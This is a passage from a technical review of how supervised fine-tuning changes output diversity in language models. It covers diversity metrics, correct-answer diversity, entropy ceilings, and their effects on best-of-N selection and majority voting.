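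### Smaller fine-tuning runs

Olmo 3's developers used millions of training examples over several stages. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested a more typical run, a single pass through the roughly 52,000 examples in Alpaca. They compressed the original weights to 4 bits and trained only an adapter. They measured Self-BLEU on the endings of 100 short stories and on responses to 129 short questions.

| Model | Stories, before and after SFT | Questions, before and after SFT |
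|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4, 22.5 | 12.7, 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3, 24.5 | 13.9, 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3, 23.8 | 8.4, 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5, 22.6 | 12.2, 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9, 22.3 | 31.5, 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8, 24.8 | 17.6, 46.6 |

Overlap rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Klypa and Cherednichenko say the first three models had only been pre-trained before SFT, so these models give the cleanest test of its effect. Overlap rose substantially for all three on both sets. Quality ratings rose in all 12 comparisons. Some of the extra overlap on the questions probably occurs because answers now stay on the subject, and Self-BLEU cannot distinguish this from a loss of useful alternatives.

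Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts with responses from several models. They sampled 32 responses to each of 100 questions. Higher scores mean more variety on all three measures in the table.

| Model | Distinct n-grams within a response | 100 − Self-BLEU | Embedding distance × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
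| Pre-trained | 23.3 | 73.6 | 14.2 |
| After ordinary SFT | 22.5 | 71.1 | 13.9 |
| After GEM | 25.8 | 75.4 | 15.4 |

Li and colleagues say that ordinary SFT significantly reduces diversity, but their scores fell by only 2–3% of the starting values, and the table has no error bars. The choice of baseline may explain part of the difference from Olmo 3. Li and colleagues showed the pre-trained model five examples before each question, which they acknowledge somewhat restricts its outputs. That model's embedding distance was 0.14, less than half the 0.32 that Karouzos and colleagues measured for pre-trained Olmo 3 on Alpaca prompts. After SFT, the distances were almost the same, at 0.139 for Llama and 0.141 for Think-SFT. This match may be a coincidence, since the models and questions differ, but it suggests that the studies found different drops more because of their starting points than because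 of their fine-tuned models.

GEM is a training loss that Li and colleagues designed to preserve variety. During training, the logit of each competing token falls by an amount set by a probability. GEM sharpens these probabilities, so training lowers the logits of the most likely competitors more and those of rare ones less. Training with GEM raised all three diversity scores above the pre-trained model's.

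Some of that gain may be equivalent to sampling at a higher temperature. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as ordinary SFT on a sharpened version of the model's distribution. With unlimited training, a GEM model with Li and colleagues' setting would match an ordinary SFT model sampled at a temperature of about 1.4. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that real training stops well before that point, so the models still differ. Comparing the two models across a range of sampling temperatures would show how large the difference is.

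Token entropy exaggerates the difference in output diversity between the two losses. On test examples from UltraFeedback, entropy was 81% higher after GEM than after ordinary SFT (0.76 versus 0.42). The three text measures, taken on other prompts, rose by only 6–15%. Probability can spread over tokens that barely affect the meaning of the finished text, and truncated sampling may never draw the rarest of them.

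A different loss function can also preserve variety in the setting where Klypa and Cherednichenko found large drops in variety. Their method, TOFU, combines GEM with extra weight on training tokens to which the model still gives a low probability. On the stories, TOFU reduced Self-BLEU to between 10.8 and 12.7 for all six models, close to where most of them started. It lowered quality by at most 0.2 points compared with ordinary SFT.

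### Length and the embedding model

SFT often changes how long outputs are and where they stop, and either change can affect a diversity score. In an example from Li and colleagues, pre-trained Llama answers a question about a town by repeating the question over and over. A model that learns to end its answer scores higher on EAD, which may explain much of the rise in scores on story writing.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that length does not explain their results, because tasks with similar answer lengths had different diversity. GSM8K answers averaged 137 words and had a mean distance of 0.13, while TruthfulQA answers averaged 142 words and had a mean distance of 0.26. But this compares tasks, averaged over all 13 models, so it doesn't show whether one checkpoint scored lower than another because its answers were longer or shorter. To check that, a tester can cut all outputs to the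 same number of tokens, or compare only prompts on which both checkpoints wrote answers of similar length.

Embedding models also have length limits. Karouzos and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default reads only the first 384 tokens of a text. The stories in their study averaged 704 words, so unless they changed this setting, two stories with the same opening and different endings would get nearly identical embeddings.

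The embedding model can even reverse a ranking. Karouzos and colleagues scored the HumanEval programs that passed the tests with all-mpnet-base-v2, with UniXcoder, an embedding model made for code, and with AST distance. For the Instruct line, the results were:

| Checkpoint | all-mpnet-base-v2 | UniXcoder | AST distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.591 |
| After DPO | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.674 |
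| After reinforcement learning | 0.091 | 0.142 | 0.593 |

The checkpoint after DPO is the least varied by UniXcoder and the most varied by AST distance. It also ranks first by AST distance on MBPP, so that ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. The programs may have become more alike in purpose and style but more varied in structure.

To interpret an embedding score, the tester can also score two sets of known cases from the same task: paraphrases of a single solution, and solutions that use different methods. If the distances within both sets are about the same, the embedding model cannot detect a loss of methods on that task. If the distances are larger in the set with different methods, the tester can see where a checkpoint's score falls between the two.

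### Agreement with human judgement

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2021) studied how well automatic diversity scores match people's judgements. Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper for its finding that automatic measures lag behind human judgement. Embedding models have improved since 2021, so the gap may now be smaller, but all the diversity results for Olmo 3 still come from automatic scores.

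Newer tests use a classifier to judge whether two outputs differ meaningfully. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, collects several responses to each prompt and uses a specialised model to count the distinct ones, giving more weight to meaning than to wording. Klypa and Cherednichenko found that this count ranked the training losses in largely the same order as Self-BLEU. This agreement makes it less likely that their results depend on wording alone, although both scores are automatic.

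Most projects can run a small human check. The tester draws two answers from one checkpoint for each of 200 prompts, hides which checkpoint wrote them, and asks a reader whether they use the same method. The standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points for the share of pairs with different methods, and at most 5 for the difference between two checkpoints. If readers saw different methods in half of the reference model's pairs, a 62% fall would lower the share by 31 points, which this test would easily detect. A 2% fall, like the one Li and colleagues measured in embedding distance, would lower it by only one point and take thousands of prompts to detect.

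## Separating lost variety from removed errors

Because a diversity score counts wrong answers too, a fall in it can mix improvement with loss. Counting pairs shows how much of a fall can come from removed errors alone. If a share a of the answers to a problem are correct, two random answers are both correct with probability a², both wrong with probability (1 − a)², and mixed otherwise. The mean distance over all answers is then

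D(all) = a² × D(correct) + 2a(1 − a) × D(mixed) + (1 − a)² × D(wrong)

Suppose that pairs of correct answers are 0.10 apart on average and all other pairs are 0.20 apart. Raising accuracy from 50% to 95% then lowers the mean distance from 0.175 to 0.110, a fall of 37%, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

A tester can remove the wrong answers before scoring diversity, or work out how much variety the gain in accuracy necessarily removed and count only the remaining loss as narrowing.

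### Scoring the correct answers alone

Correct-answer diversity is the variety among a model's correct outputs alone. Karouzos and colleagues measured it for Olmo 3 on six tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. They computed the mean embedding distance among all 16 answers to each prompt, then among the correct answers for prompts that had at least two. They treat the part of the drop in diversity that remains among correct answers as genuine narrowing and the rest as quality control.

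They report that 83% of the fall in variety remains on IFEval after accounting for removed errors, compared with 57–64% on the three maths sets, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. If so, removed errors explain nearly all of the lost variety on HumanEval, a programming test, but very little of it on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows format instructions.

The scores behind these shares suggest more narrowing. The table compares the pre-trained model with Think-SFT, the version fine-tuned on two teachers' answers. The last column divides the fall in score among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

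| Task | All answers, before and after SFT | Correct answers, before and after SFT | Share of the fall that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349, 0.191 | 0.333, 0.180 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 0.172, 0.061 | 0.135, 0.060 | 68% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146, 0.054 | 0.119, 0.051 | 74% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198, 0.107 | 0.145, 0.080 | 71% |
| MBPP | 0.291, 0.081 | 0.196, 0.058 | 66% |

The largest disagreement is on MBPP, where the figures for the finished Think and Instruct models are also 65% and 62%. The published 38% may be the share that quality control explains, reported by mistake in place of the share that remains, but this is a guess. Diversity measures made for code support the higher figure. Among MBPP programs that passed the tests, Think-SFT lowered the structural (AST) distance from 0.927 to 0.533 and the UniXcoder embedding distance from 0.310 to 0.124. Most of the lost variety on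 MBPP therefore looks like real narrowing.

The IFEval share probably overstates the loss. The checker tests only whether a response meets constraints such as a required length or format, so an irrelevant response can pass. Some of the variety among the pre-trained model's responses that pass may be rambling rather than useful variety. The maths checks have a milder form of this weakness because they look only at the final answer.

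### When one model has few correct answers

The HumanEval result is much less certain than the others because the pre-trained model solved very few problems. Between the pre-trained model and Instruct-SFT, the mean distance fell from 0.411 to 0.112 over all answers but only from 0.123 to 0.109 among correct ones, a drop about 5% as large. The pre-trained model solved 23 of the 164 problems (14%) within 16 tries. At a success rate of 1.6%, it wrote about 42 correct programs in total, so at most about 20 problems can have had the two correct programs needed to measure a distance between them.

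Even that estimate is uncertain. The table that reports correct-answer diversity lists the pre-trained model's accuracy as 18%, which is impossible for a model that solves only 14% of the problems in 16 tries. The two analyses must have scored its programs differently.

Having few correct answers distorts the comparison in two ways. The first is that the two models are scored on different sets of problems. A weak model tends to give at least two correct answers only on its easiest problems, whereas the fine-tuned model's score covers nearly all the problems. If easy problems have one obvious solution, the weak model's correct answers will look alike, and the comparison will hide any narrowing caused by fine-tuning.

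The second distortion comes from the number of correct answers. Suppose two models both choose evenly among four correct methods. Two correct answers contain 1.75 different methods on average, while 15 contain 3.95, so a model with two correct answers appears to use fewer than half as many methods as a model with 15. The Vendi Score has the same bias. On GSM8K, the pre-trained Olmo 3 scored 1.7 with about 8.5 correct answers per problem, and the finished Think model scored 1.3 with about 15. Using the same number of correct answers for both models would widen that gap. The mean distance doesn't have this bias, but with two correct answers it depends on a single pair and is very noisy.

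To correct both distortions, the tester chooses a number m, such as 4, and keeps only the problems on which both checkpoints have at least m correct answers. The tester then scores many random subsets of m correct answers from each checkpoint and averages the results. For a count of methods, an exact formula replaces the random subsets. If c answers are correct and c_j of them use method j, the expected number of methods among m correct answers is

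Σ_j [1 − C(c − c_j, m) / C(c, m)]

The counting argument behind the pass@k estimator, applied to each method in turn, gives the expected number of distinct methods in a random sample of correct answers. If 15 correct answers use three methods 10, 4 and 1 times, two of those answers drawn at random without replacement use 1.51 methods on average.

This matching discards the hardest problems, where SFT can reduce coverage the most. Drawing more samples from the weaker model keeps more problems in the comparison, but at a success probability of 1.6%, it takes 250 samples on average to get four correct answers. A report should state how many problems remain and give pass@k for the full set, so readers can see what the matched comparison leaves out.

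### The highest entropy possible at a given accuracy

When a model chooses from a finite list, a tester can calculate how much variety a given accuracy permits. Suppose that k of n options are right and the model picks a right one with probability p. Its entropy is greatest when it spreads p evenly over the right options and 1 − p evenly over the wrong ones:

H_max(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + p ln k + (1 − p) ln(n − k)

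The first two terms measure uncertainty about whether the choice is right, and the other two measure uncertainty about which right or wrong option it is.

With one right option and nine wrong ones, raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers this ceiling on entropy from 2.15 to 0.54 nats, so a model at the ceiling must lose 1.6 nats to become that accurate. With four right options and six wrong ones, the ceiling falls from 2.28 to 1.75 nats, so the same gain in accuracy requires a loss of only about 0.5 nats.

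Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, call this the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling and apply it to four versions of tic-tac-toe. These are the ordinary game and versions played on a 15-cell extended board, on the 12 corners of two joined cubes, and on a 5 × 5 grid where players try to form squares. A program finds every best move in each position of the first three games. On the 5 × 5 grid, it looks only four moves ahead and estimates the rest, so the moves it identifies as best are approximate.

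Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with adapters for 18 epochs on three of the games and 12 on the largest. One kind of training set listed a single best move for each position, and the other listed every best move. Both kinds used the same positions and the same number of examples, so where a position had three best moves, the first kind repeated one of them three times. Each kind came in two formats, with and without written reasoning before the move. For every game, the researchers tested the original model and four checkpoints on 200 positions, half from training, and sampled eight moves per position.

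Variety fell quickly in the first few epochs, faster than accuracy rose. Models trained on single moves often became almost deterministic long before they played accurately, which put them well below the ceiling, while models trained on all the best moves stayed closer to it. Better play therefore cannot explain all the lost variety.

Three features of the measure affect how far the gap can be trusted.

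- Eight samples understate entropy. A player that chooses evenly among four best moves has an entropy of 1.39 nats, but eight samples give an average estimate of 1.17. It would appear to fall 0.22 nats short without having lost anything. This bias cannot explain the near-zero entropy of the single-move models or their difference from models trained on all the best moves.
- The ceiling for a whole set of positions is harder to calculate than for one. Take two positions with nine legal moves each, one with a single best move and the other with eight. At 50% accuracy on both, the average ceiling is 1.73 nats. A random player also averages 50% accuracy over the two, yet its entropy is 2.20. A curve that assumes equal accuracy on all positions is therefore not a true maximum. The tester should use each position's own accuracy instead.
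- Repeating one mistake also lowers entropy. With one right option out of ten and 90% accuracy, a model that always makes the same mistake falls 0.22 nats below the ceiling, although there was no other right option to lose.

A tester can separate useful variety from variety in mistakes, because the gap is exactly

p × (ln k − H_right) + (1 − p) × (ln(n − k) − H_wrong)

Here H_right is the entropy among right choices, and H_wrong is the entropy among wrong choices. Only the first term measures lost correct alternatives. Sha and colleagues report the whole gap, but their comparison of training sets suggests that the models lost right moves. When the models reasoned before moving, those trained on all the best moves were as accurate on familiar positions as those trained on a single move, and they kept substantially more entropy. At high accuracy, most of that extra entropy must lie among the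 best moves.

Raising the temperature did little to restore variety after single-move SFT. Sha and colleagues measured the entropy of whole games played without written reasoning. Going from a temperature of 0.3 to 0.8 raised entropy by 0.73 for the original model but by only 0.09 for the fine-tuned model. Going from 0.8 to 1.3 raised it by 0.48 and 0.06, respectively.

Training on all the best moves did not fully solve the problem, since models that answered directly after this training often remained less accurate. The study also covers only small games and one main model, which had already been post-trained. Most language tasks have no complete list of right answers, so the ceiling works better for multiple-choice decisions than for essays or proofs.

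### The case that narrowing is mostly quality control

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training removes little useful content. They compared the pre-trained Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial questions and 50 requests for advice or information. On the 50 requests, word overlap between answers to the same request rose from 0.11 for the pre-trained model to 0.34 for the chat version, and the average answer grew from 149 to 552 words. They conclude that the chat model omits unhelpful material and combines in one long answer what the pre-trained model spreads across several.

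To test this, they took one chat answer and five answers from the pre-trained model for each of the 50 requests. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered each of the five and how helpful each one was. Answers with a lot that the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful, and the chat answer already mostly covered the helpful ones.

The models' positions on the controversial questions changed in a similar way. Most of the pre-trained model's answers argued either yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides far more often. The chat model's answers also varied less across samples, so a diversity score computed across samples would fall even though each answer covered more views.

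This is good evidence that a fall in variety between answers can overstate the loss of information, at least for questions where one answer can cover the range of views. It is weaker evidence about SFT, because Llama 2 Chat was also trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. The pre-trained model was also a weak reference, because it received a bare prompt and its answers to the controversial questions averaged 37 words. Lake and colleagues partly addressed this with a second reference, the same pre-trained model with a few example answers in its prompt. This second reference gave more helpful answers, and the chat answers covered more of their content.

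Combining alternatives in one answer does not help with every task. A single program cannot usefully contain five algorithms, and best-of-N needs separate candidates to choose from. A chat answer may also receive a high coverage rating for mentioning an opposing view in one sentence, even if it does not argue for that view as someone who held it would.

Karouzos and colleagues reply that both accounts are right, in proportions that depend on the task. The maths results support this. Removing wrong answers explains part of the fall in diversity, but variety among correct solutions, measured by embedding distance, also fell. Lake and colleagues' explanation that one answer now covers what several used to does not readily apply to worked solutions. However, some of the fall in embedding distance may reflect a more uniform layout rather than fewer methods.

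### Counting distinct outputs that are good enough

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a single score that combines quality and variety, called effective semantic diversity. Its simplest form is the number of different valid outputs divided by the number of samples.

Their programming test has 108 prompts that describe an input and ask for any function that processes it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all the test inputs, even if their code is worded differently, so the comparison doesn't need embeddings.

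Shypula and colleagues compared pre-trained, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The preference-tuned models, which are trained on judgements of which answers are better, had the highest effective diversity. Their valid programs were less varied, but they produced so many more valid programs that the total variety still rose.

Both can be true. Suppose that 20% of one model's programs are valid and 90% of the pairs of its valid programs differ. For a second model, the figures are 80% and 50%. The chance that two random programs are both valid and different is 0.2² × 0.9, or 0.036, for the first model and 0.8² × 0.5, or 0.32, for the second. The second model gives a user with a few samples far more to choose from, even though its valid programs are less varied.

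Effective diversity therefore measures something different from correct-answer diversity. It suits a user who can draw only a fixed number of samples, but it can rise while training removes correct methods. A user who can keep sampling until enough valid answers appear may still prefer the first model. The comparison by Shypula and colleagues mainly concerns what preference tuning adds after SFT, so it is indirect evidence about SFT.

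Errors can raise the diversity score that Shypula and colleagues use for programs, because their formula counts a valid and an invalid program as different. A model that writes the same working program half the time and programs that crash the other half would score about 0.50. A model whose programs all work, and differ in 40% of pairs, would score only 0.40. Their formula for creative writing instead multiplies the two quality scores, so a pair counts as zero if either text has a quality score of zero. Under that rule, the first model would score 0 and the second 0.40, which is the sensible order.

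### Tasks without an automatic check

Some quality filter is necessary, even though no program can decide whether a story is good. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends that texts meet a basic quality standard before anyone scores their semantic diversity.

Shypula and colleagues used a language model as the judge for 100 creative writing prompts. It rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

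quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

This needs no cut-off between good and bad stories, but it makes the result depend heavily on the judge. A judge biased toward conventional stories will score unusual ones too low. The reference model probably writes more unusual stories, so the result will then understate how much variety fine-tuning removed.

In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, a language model judge preferred the finished Think model's stories to the pre-trained model's in 97% of comparisons, while semantic diversity fell by 63%. They treat the judge's ratings only as supporting context and did not remeasure diversity after filtering out the bad stories, so their results cannot show how much of the 63% drop came from producing fewer bad stories. The same is true of their prompts on contested topics, where a loss of viewpoints would matter most. On those prompts,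 SFT on two teachers' answers removed 75% of the variety.

A tester can do better by having a judge rate every output without knowing which checkpoint produced it, then measuring diversity among the outputs above several quality thresholds. At each threshold, the tester must compare the same number of outputs per prompt from both checkpoints. If the diversity gap between checkpoints shrinks steadily as the threshold rises, poor outputs were causing much of it. If the gap stays the same, the good outputs have become more alike too. Using different models to judge quality and measure similarity keeps one model's biases from affecting both.

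The coverage test of Lake and colleagues can also find specific losses. For each good output from the reference model, a judge checks whether any of the fine-tuned model's outputs contains the same idea. Checking the whole set, rather than a single answer, gives credit for ideas that appear in only some of the model's samples. A second batch from the reference model serves as a control, because even an unchanged model will miss some ideas by chance. If the fine-tuned outputs miss 30% of the good ideas and the second batch misses 20%, only the extra 10 points suggest a loss. It also helps to have a person read some of the missed outputs to see what disappeared and whether it was worth keeping.

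## Measuring the effect on best-of-N selection and majority voting

A varied set of answers helps a user only if a selector can pick out a good one. Best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems on which the selector picks a correct answer, therefore depends on both the answers and the selector. A perfect selector succeeds whenever at least one of the N answers is correct, so its accuracy is pass@N. Picking at random gives pass@1. Most real selectors fall between the two, though a bad one can do worse than random.

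### Coverage failures and selection failures

The shortfall from 100% has two parts:

1 − accuracy = (1 − pass@N) + (pass@N − accuracy)

The first part is the share of problems where none of the N answers is correct, so no selector could solve them. The second is the share where at least one answer is correct but the selector chooses an incorrect one.

The Olmo 3 results of Karouzos and colleagues show why the split matters. For each geometry problem from MATH, they took a majority vote over the final answers of 16 samples.

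| | Vote correct | Correct answer present but outvoted | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 24.6% | 25.7% | 49.7% |
| Think-SFT | 54.7% | 4.8% | 40.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the voted score by 30 points, and 21 of those came from fewer selection failures. With a perfect selector, the fine-tuned model would lead by only 9 points, so a team with a reliable verifier gains much less from this fine-tuning than a team that relies on voting. Some of the outvoted correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which pass@16 counts as successes, so the middle column overstates how many correctly reasoned answers a better selector could recover.

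### Comparing checkpoints

To compare checkpoints, the tester fixes the selector, the values of N and the compute budget, then plots each checkpoint's accuracy and pass@N against N on the same axes. At each N, the gap between a checkpoint's two curves is the share of problems where the samples included a correct answer but the selector didn't choose it.

One batch of n answers per problem is enough for the whole curve if the selector scores each answer separately. The tester ranks the answers from highest score (i = 1) to lowest. The answer at rank i wins a random set of N if the set includes it and nothing ranked above it, so an unbiased estimate of best-of-N accuracy on the problem is

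Σ C(n − i, N − 1) / C(n, N), summed over the correct answers

Suppose a tester draws four answers and only the second-ranked one is correct. For N = 2, the estimate is 2/6, or 0.33, while pass@2 is 0.50. If the selector ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, the sum would reduce to the pass@k estimator. The winner of a majority vote depends on the whole set, so this shortcut doesn't apply and the tester averages the result over many random sets of N answers. In both cases, n should be several times N to reduce noise.

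The selector must be the same for every checkpoint, and it should not favour one of them. A verifier trained on one checkpoint's answers may be better at detecting that checkpoint's mistakes. The final score must also come from a source other than the selector, because otherwise the test measures only how highly the selector scores the model's answers.

Two checkpoints can use very different amounts of compute at the same N. If the reference model writes 500 tokens per answer and the fine-tuned model writes 5,000, then 16 samples from the fine-tuned model use as many tokens as 160 from the reference model. A second plot, with total tokens on the horizontal axis and the selector's own compute included, shows which checkpoint performs better for a given compute budget.

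Comparing models at a single value of N can be misleading, because their accuracy curves may cross as N grows. On HumanEval, the finished Think model solves 87.7% of problems with one sample, while the finished Instruct model solves 81.2%. With 16 samples and a perfect selector, Instruct leads by 98.2% to 95.7%. That lead is four problems out of 164, so it is weak evidence about these two models. The lead of Dang and colleagues' weight-averaged model also grew with N.

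### Why voting depends on the wrong answers

Majority voting groups the samples by final answer and returns the most common one, so it needs no reward model or tests. With enough samples, it returns the model's most probable final answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Pass@k depends only on p and ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. For a vote, that spread can decide everything. Take two problems with p = 0.3. On the first, seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. On the second, one wrong answer has 0.4 and three others have 0.1 each. If ties break at random, the chance that the vote is correct is:

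| Votes | Wrong answers scattered | One common wrong answer | pass@N for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 16 | 69% | 31% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 97% | 17% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 100% |

SFT can make majority voting less accurate without changing pass@k, by concentrating scattered errors on one wrong answer. It can also make voting more accurate by spreading errors that were concentrated on one wrong answer across several.

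Narrowing does not always harm a vote. Suppose fine-tuning only sharpens the distribution over final answers, squaring each probability and rescaling. On the first problem, p rises from 0.30 to 0.56. A vote over unlimited samples is right both before and after, but the gain from voting shrinks from 70 points to 44 because single answers have improved. A smaller gain from voting is therefore not evidence of harm. The tester should compare the voted accuracies before and after fine-tuning, and count the problems on which the most common answer changed from right to wrong.

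It also helps to record, for each problem, the share of samples that give the correct answer and the share that give the most common wrong answer. The difference between the two shows whether more votes would make the majority answer more or less likely to be correct. The scoring program has to count equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same answer, or it will split the votes for a correct answer.

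### What Olmo 3 gained from voting

On GSM8K, majority voting over 16 answers raised the pre-trained Olmo 3's accuracy by 24 points, from 56.0% to 80.4%. The finished Think model gained 0.4 points and reached 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the correct answers are, arguing that 16 nearly identical ones provide no independent signal.

A simpler explanation for most of that contrast is that the Think model had less room to improve. It already answered 93% of the problems correctly in one attempt, and every model's pass@16 was between 94% and 97%, so even a perfect selector could have added at most about 4 points. The pre-trained model had almost 39 points to gain. Think's voted score was still 13 points higher than the pre-trained model's, despite its tiny gain from voting.

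A fairer test compares models with equal accuracy. Two models scored about 49% with one sample on the algebra problems from MATH: RL-Zero-Math, which had no SFT, and the finished Think model with its step-by-step reasoning suppressed. RL-Zero-Math had about twice the correct-answer diversity (0.119 against 0.055) and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7. With 500 problems, each gain has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

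The cause of this difference is less clear, because the two models also differed in coverage. RL-Zero-Math had a pass@16 of 79.2%, which left it about 30 points to gain from voting, while the Think model had a pass@16 of 68.2%, which left it about 20. RL-Zero-Math gained half of its available points and the Think model a little over a third. If RL-Zero-Math had also gained only a third or so, its gain would have been about 11 points. By this rough estimate, greater coverage accounts for half of the difference.

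Correct-answer diversity cannot affect a vote directly. Voting counts final answers, so two correct solutions to the dollar problem each add one vote for 80, whether they use the same method or different ones. The result depends on how often the model reaches each final answer. Of two models with 50% accuracy, one with p = 0.5 on every problem and scattered errors gains up to 50 points from voting, while one with p = 1 on half of the problems and 0 on the rest gains nothing. Either model's solutions could be uniform or varied. Varied solution texts may still be a useful sign that a model's final answers vary too, which would explain why the two measures move together on the maths tests.

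The measures rank the finished Instruct and Think models differently on CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of a short Python function. Instruct had more correct-answer diversity than Think (0.139 against 0.074) and a higher pass@16 (76.2% against 65.5%). Yet voting added only 3.0 points to Instruct's score, from 18.0% to 21.0%, and 13.6 points to Think's, from 15.8% to 29.4%. The paper's analysis of correct answers lists different starting accuracies, 23% for Instruct and 12% for Think, but those figures would make Think's advantage from voting larger. Instruct's wrong votes may have been concentrated on a few common mistakes, which neither correct-answer diversity nor pass@16 would show.

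On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse:

| Model | One sample | 16 votes | Embedding distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 10.0% | 8.6% | 0.353 |
| RL-Zero-Code | 12.2% | 8.2% | 0.348 |
| Think | 8.6% | 6.9% | 0.075 |
| Instruct | 8.1% | 8.0% | 0.115 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse amplifies the error when a model's dominant answer is wrong. But two of the most varied models also lost accuracy with voting, and RL-Zero-Code lost the most. Voting picks a wrong answer whenever that answer is more common than the right one, which can happen even if the model's outputs haven't narrowed. A varied model may even lose more accuracy than one that has settled on the misconception, because it still gives the right answer in some samples and voting discards them.

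### Best-of-N after a loss that preserves variety

GEM, the training loss that Li and colleagues designed to preserve variety, allows a cleaner comparison because it hardly changes the quality of single answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and with ordinary SFT, then drew 32 responses to each of 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. A reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, picked the best of the 32. The table gives the estimated rate at which the response beat GPT-4's. Lower values of GEM's setting β protect less likely tokens more, and β = 1 gives them no extra protection.

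| Training loss | One response | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5% | 47.3% |
| GEM, β = 1.0 | 24.7% | 47.5% |
| GEM, β = 0.9 | 24.7% | 48.3% |
| GEM, β = 0.8 | 24.8% | 49.4% |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | 24.9% | 50.4% |
| GEM, β = 0.6 | 24.3% | 50.1% |

Single-response scores stay within 0.6 points of one another, while the best-of-32 score rises steadily as β falls to 0.7. This trend is stronger evidence that the extra diversity helps selection than a comparison of two models would be. GEM also matched ordinary SFT with about half as many samples.

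However, the win rates have a serious weakness, because Li and colleagues calculated them from reward scores, apparently using the same reward model that picked the responses. If so, the experiment shows that a batch of 32 GEM responses contains higher-scoring ones, but it doesn't show that people would prefer them.

The programming result avoids this problem. On HumanEval, GEM and ordinary SFT solved almost the same share of problems with one sample, 32.6% and 32.7%, but GEM's pass@100 was 82.5% and SFT's was 75.5%. Pass@100 is equivalent to best-of-100 with a perfect selector. The paper's introduction gives larger gains than its results section, 8 points instead of 7 for programming and 5 instead of 3.1 for chat.

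Voting benefited much less from the extra variety:

| GSM8K | Greedy answer | 16 votes | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 49.7% | 67.3% | 88.8% |
| GEM | 51.3% | 69.5% | 91.1% |

GEM leads ordinary SFT by 2.2 points with majority voting over 16 answers, but it already led by 1.6 points with greedy answers, where the model always takes the most probable token. Voting added about as much for ordinary SFT (17.6 points) as for GEM (18.2 points).

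All these comparisons use a sampling temperature of 0.6 with unlikely tokens cut off. Since GEM acts partly like a higher temperature, ordinary SFT might close some of the gap if each model used its own best setting.

### When a larger N makes things worse

Pass@N can only rise with N, but best-of-N accuracy can fall. An imperfect selector scores some wrong answers too highly, and a larger N makes it more likely that one of them will outscore every correct answer in the sample. Researchers call this over-optimisation of the reward model, or reward hacking. It does not happen if the selector ranks all answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whichever model generates the answers.

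Over-optimisation can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints. On one hard problem, a selector might pick a correct answer whenever there is one, unless the set contains a rare type of wrong answer, which it picks instead. A varied checkpoint answers correctly 30% of the time and produces the rare wrong type 1% of the time. For a narrowed checkpoint, the figures are 20% and 0.1%.

| N | Varied checkpoint | Narrowed checkpoint |
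|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 73% | 59% |
| 16 | 85% | 96% |
| 64 | 53% | 94% |

More varied samples improve best-of-N selection only while the selector can judge them reliably. The varied checkpoint has higher pass@N at every N, but it does worse under best-of-N selection from N = 16 on because more of its samples are bad answers that the selector scores too highly.

Experiments find the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a way to study it without asking people to judge every answer. A "gold" reward model replaces the human judges, and its labels are used to train a proxy reward model. The proxy selects answers, and the gold model scores the selected answers. The gold score can fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

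*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) used a similar design with weak proxies trained on 1,000 to 4,000 examples. The average rank correlation between proxy and gold scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. As N grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell.

How soon the fall begins depends on the selector. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested best-of-N on summaries with N up to 2,048. Selection by ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, deteriorated at a much smaller N than selection by a reward model trained on human preferences. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) also found that weaker evaluators became more likely to choose badly as the number of candidates grew from 16 to 64.

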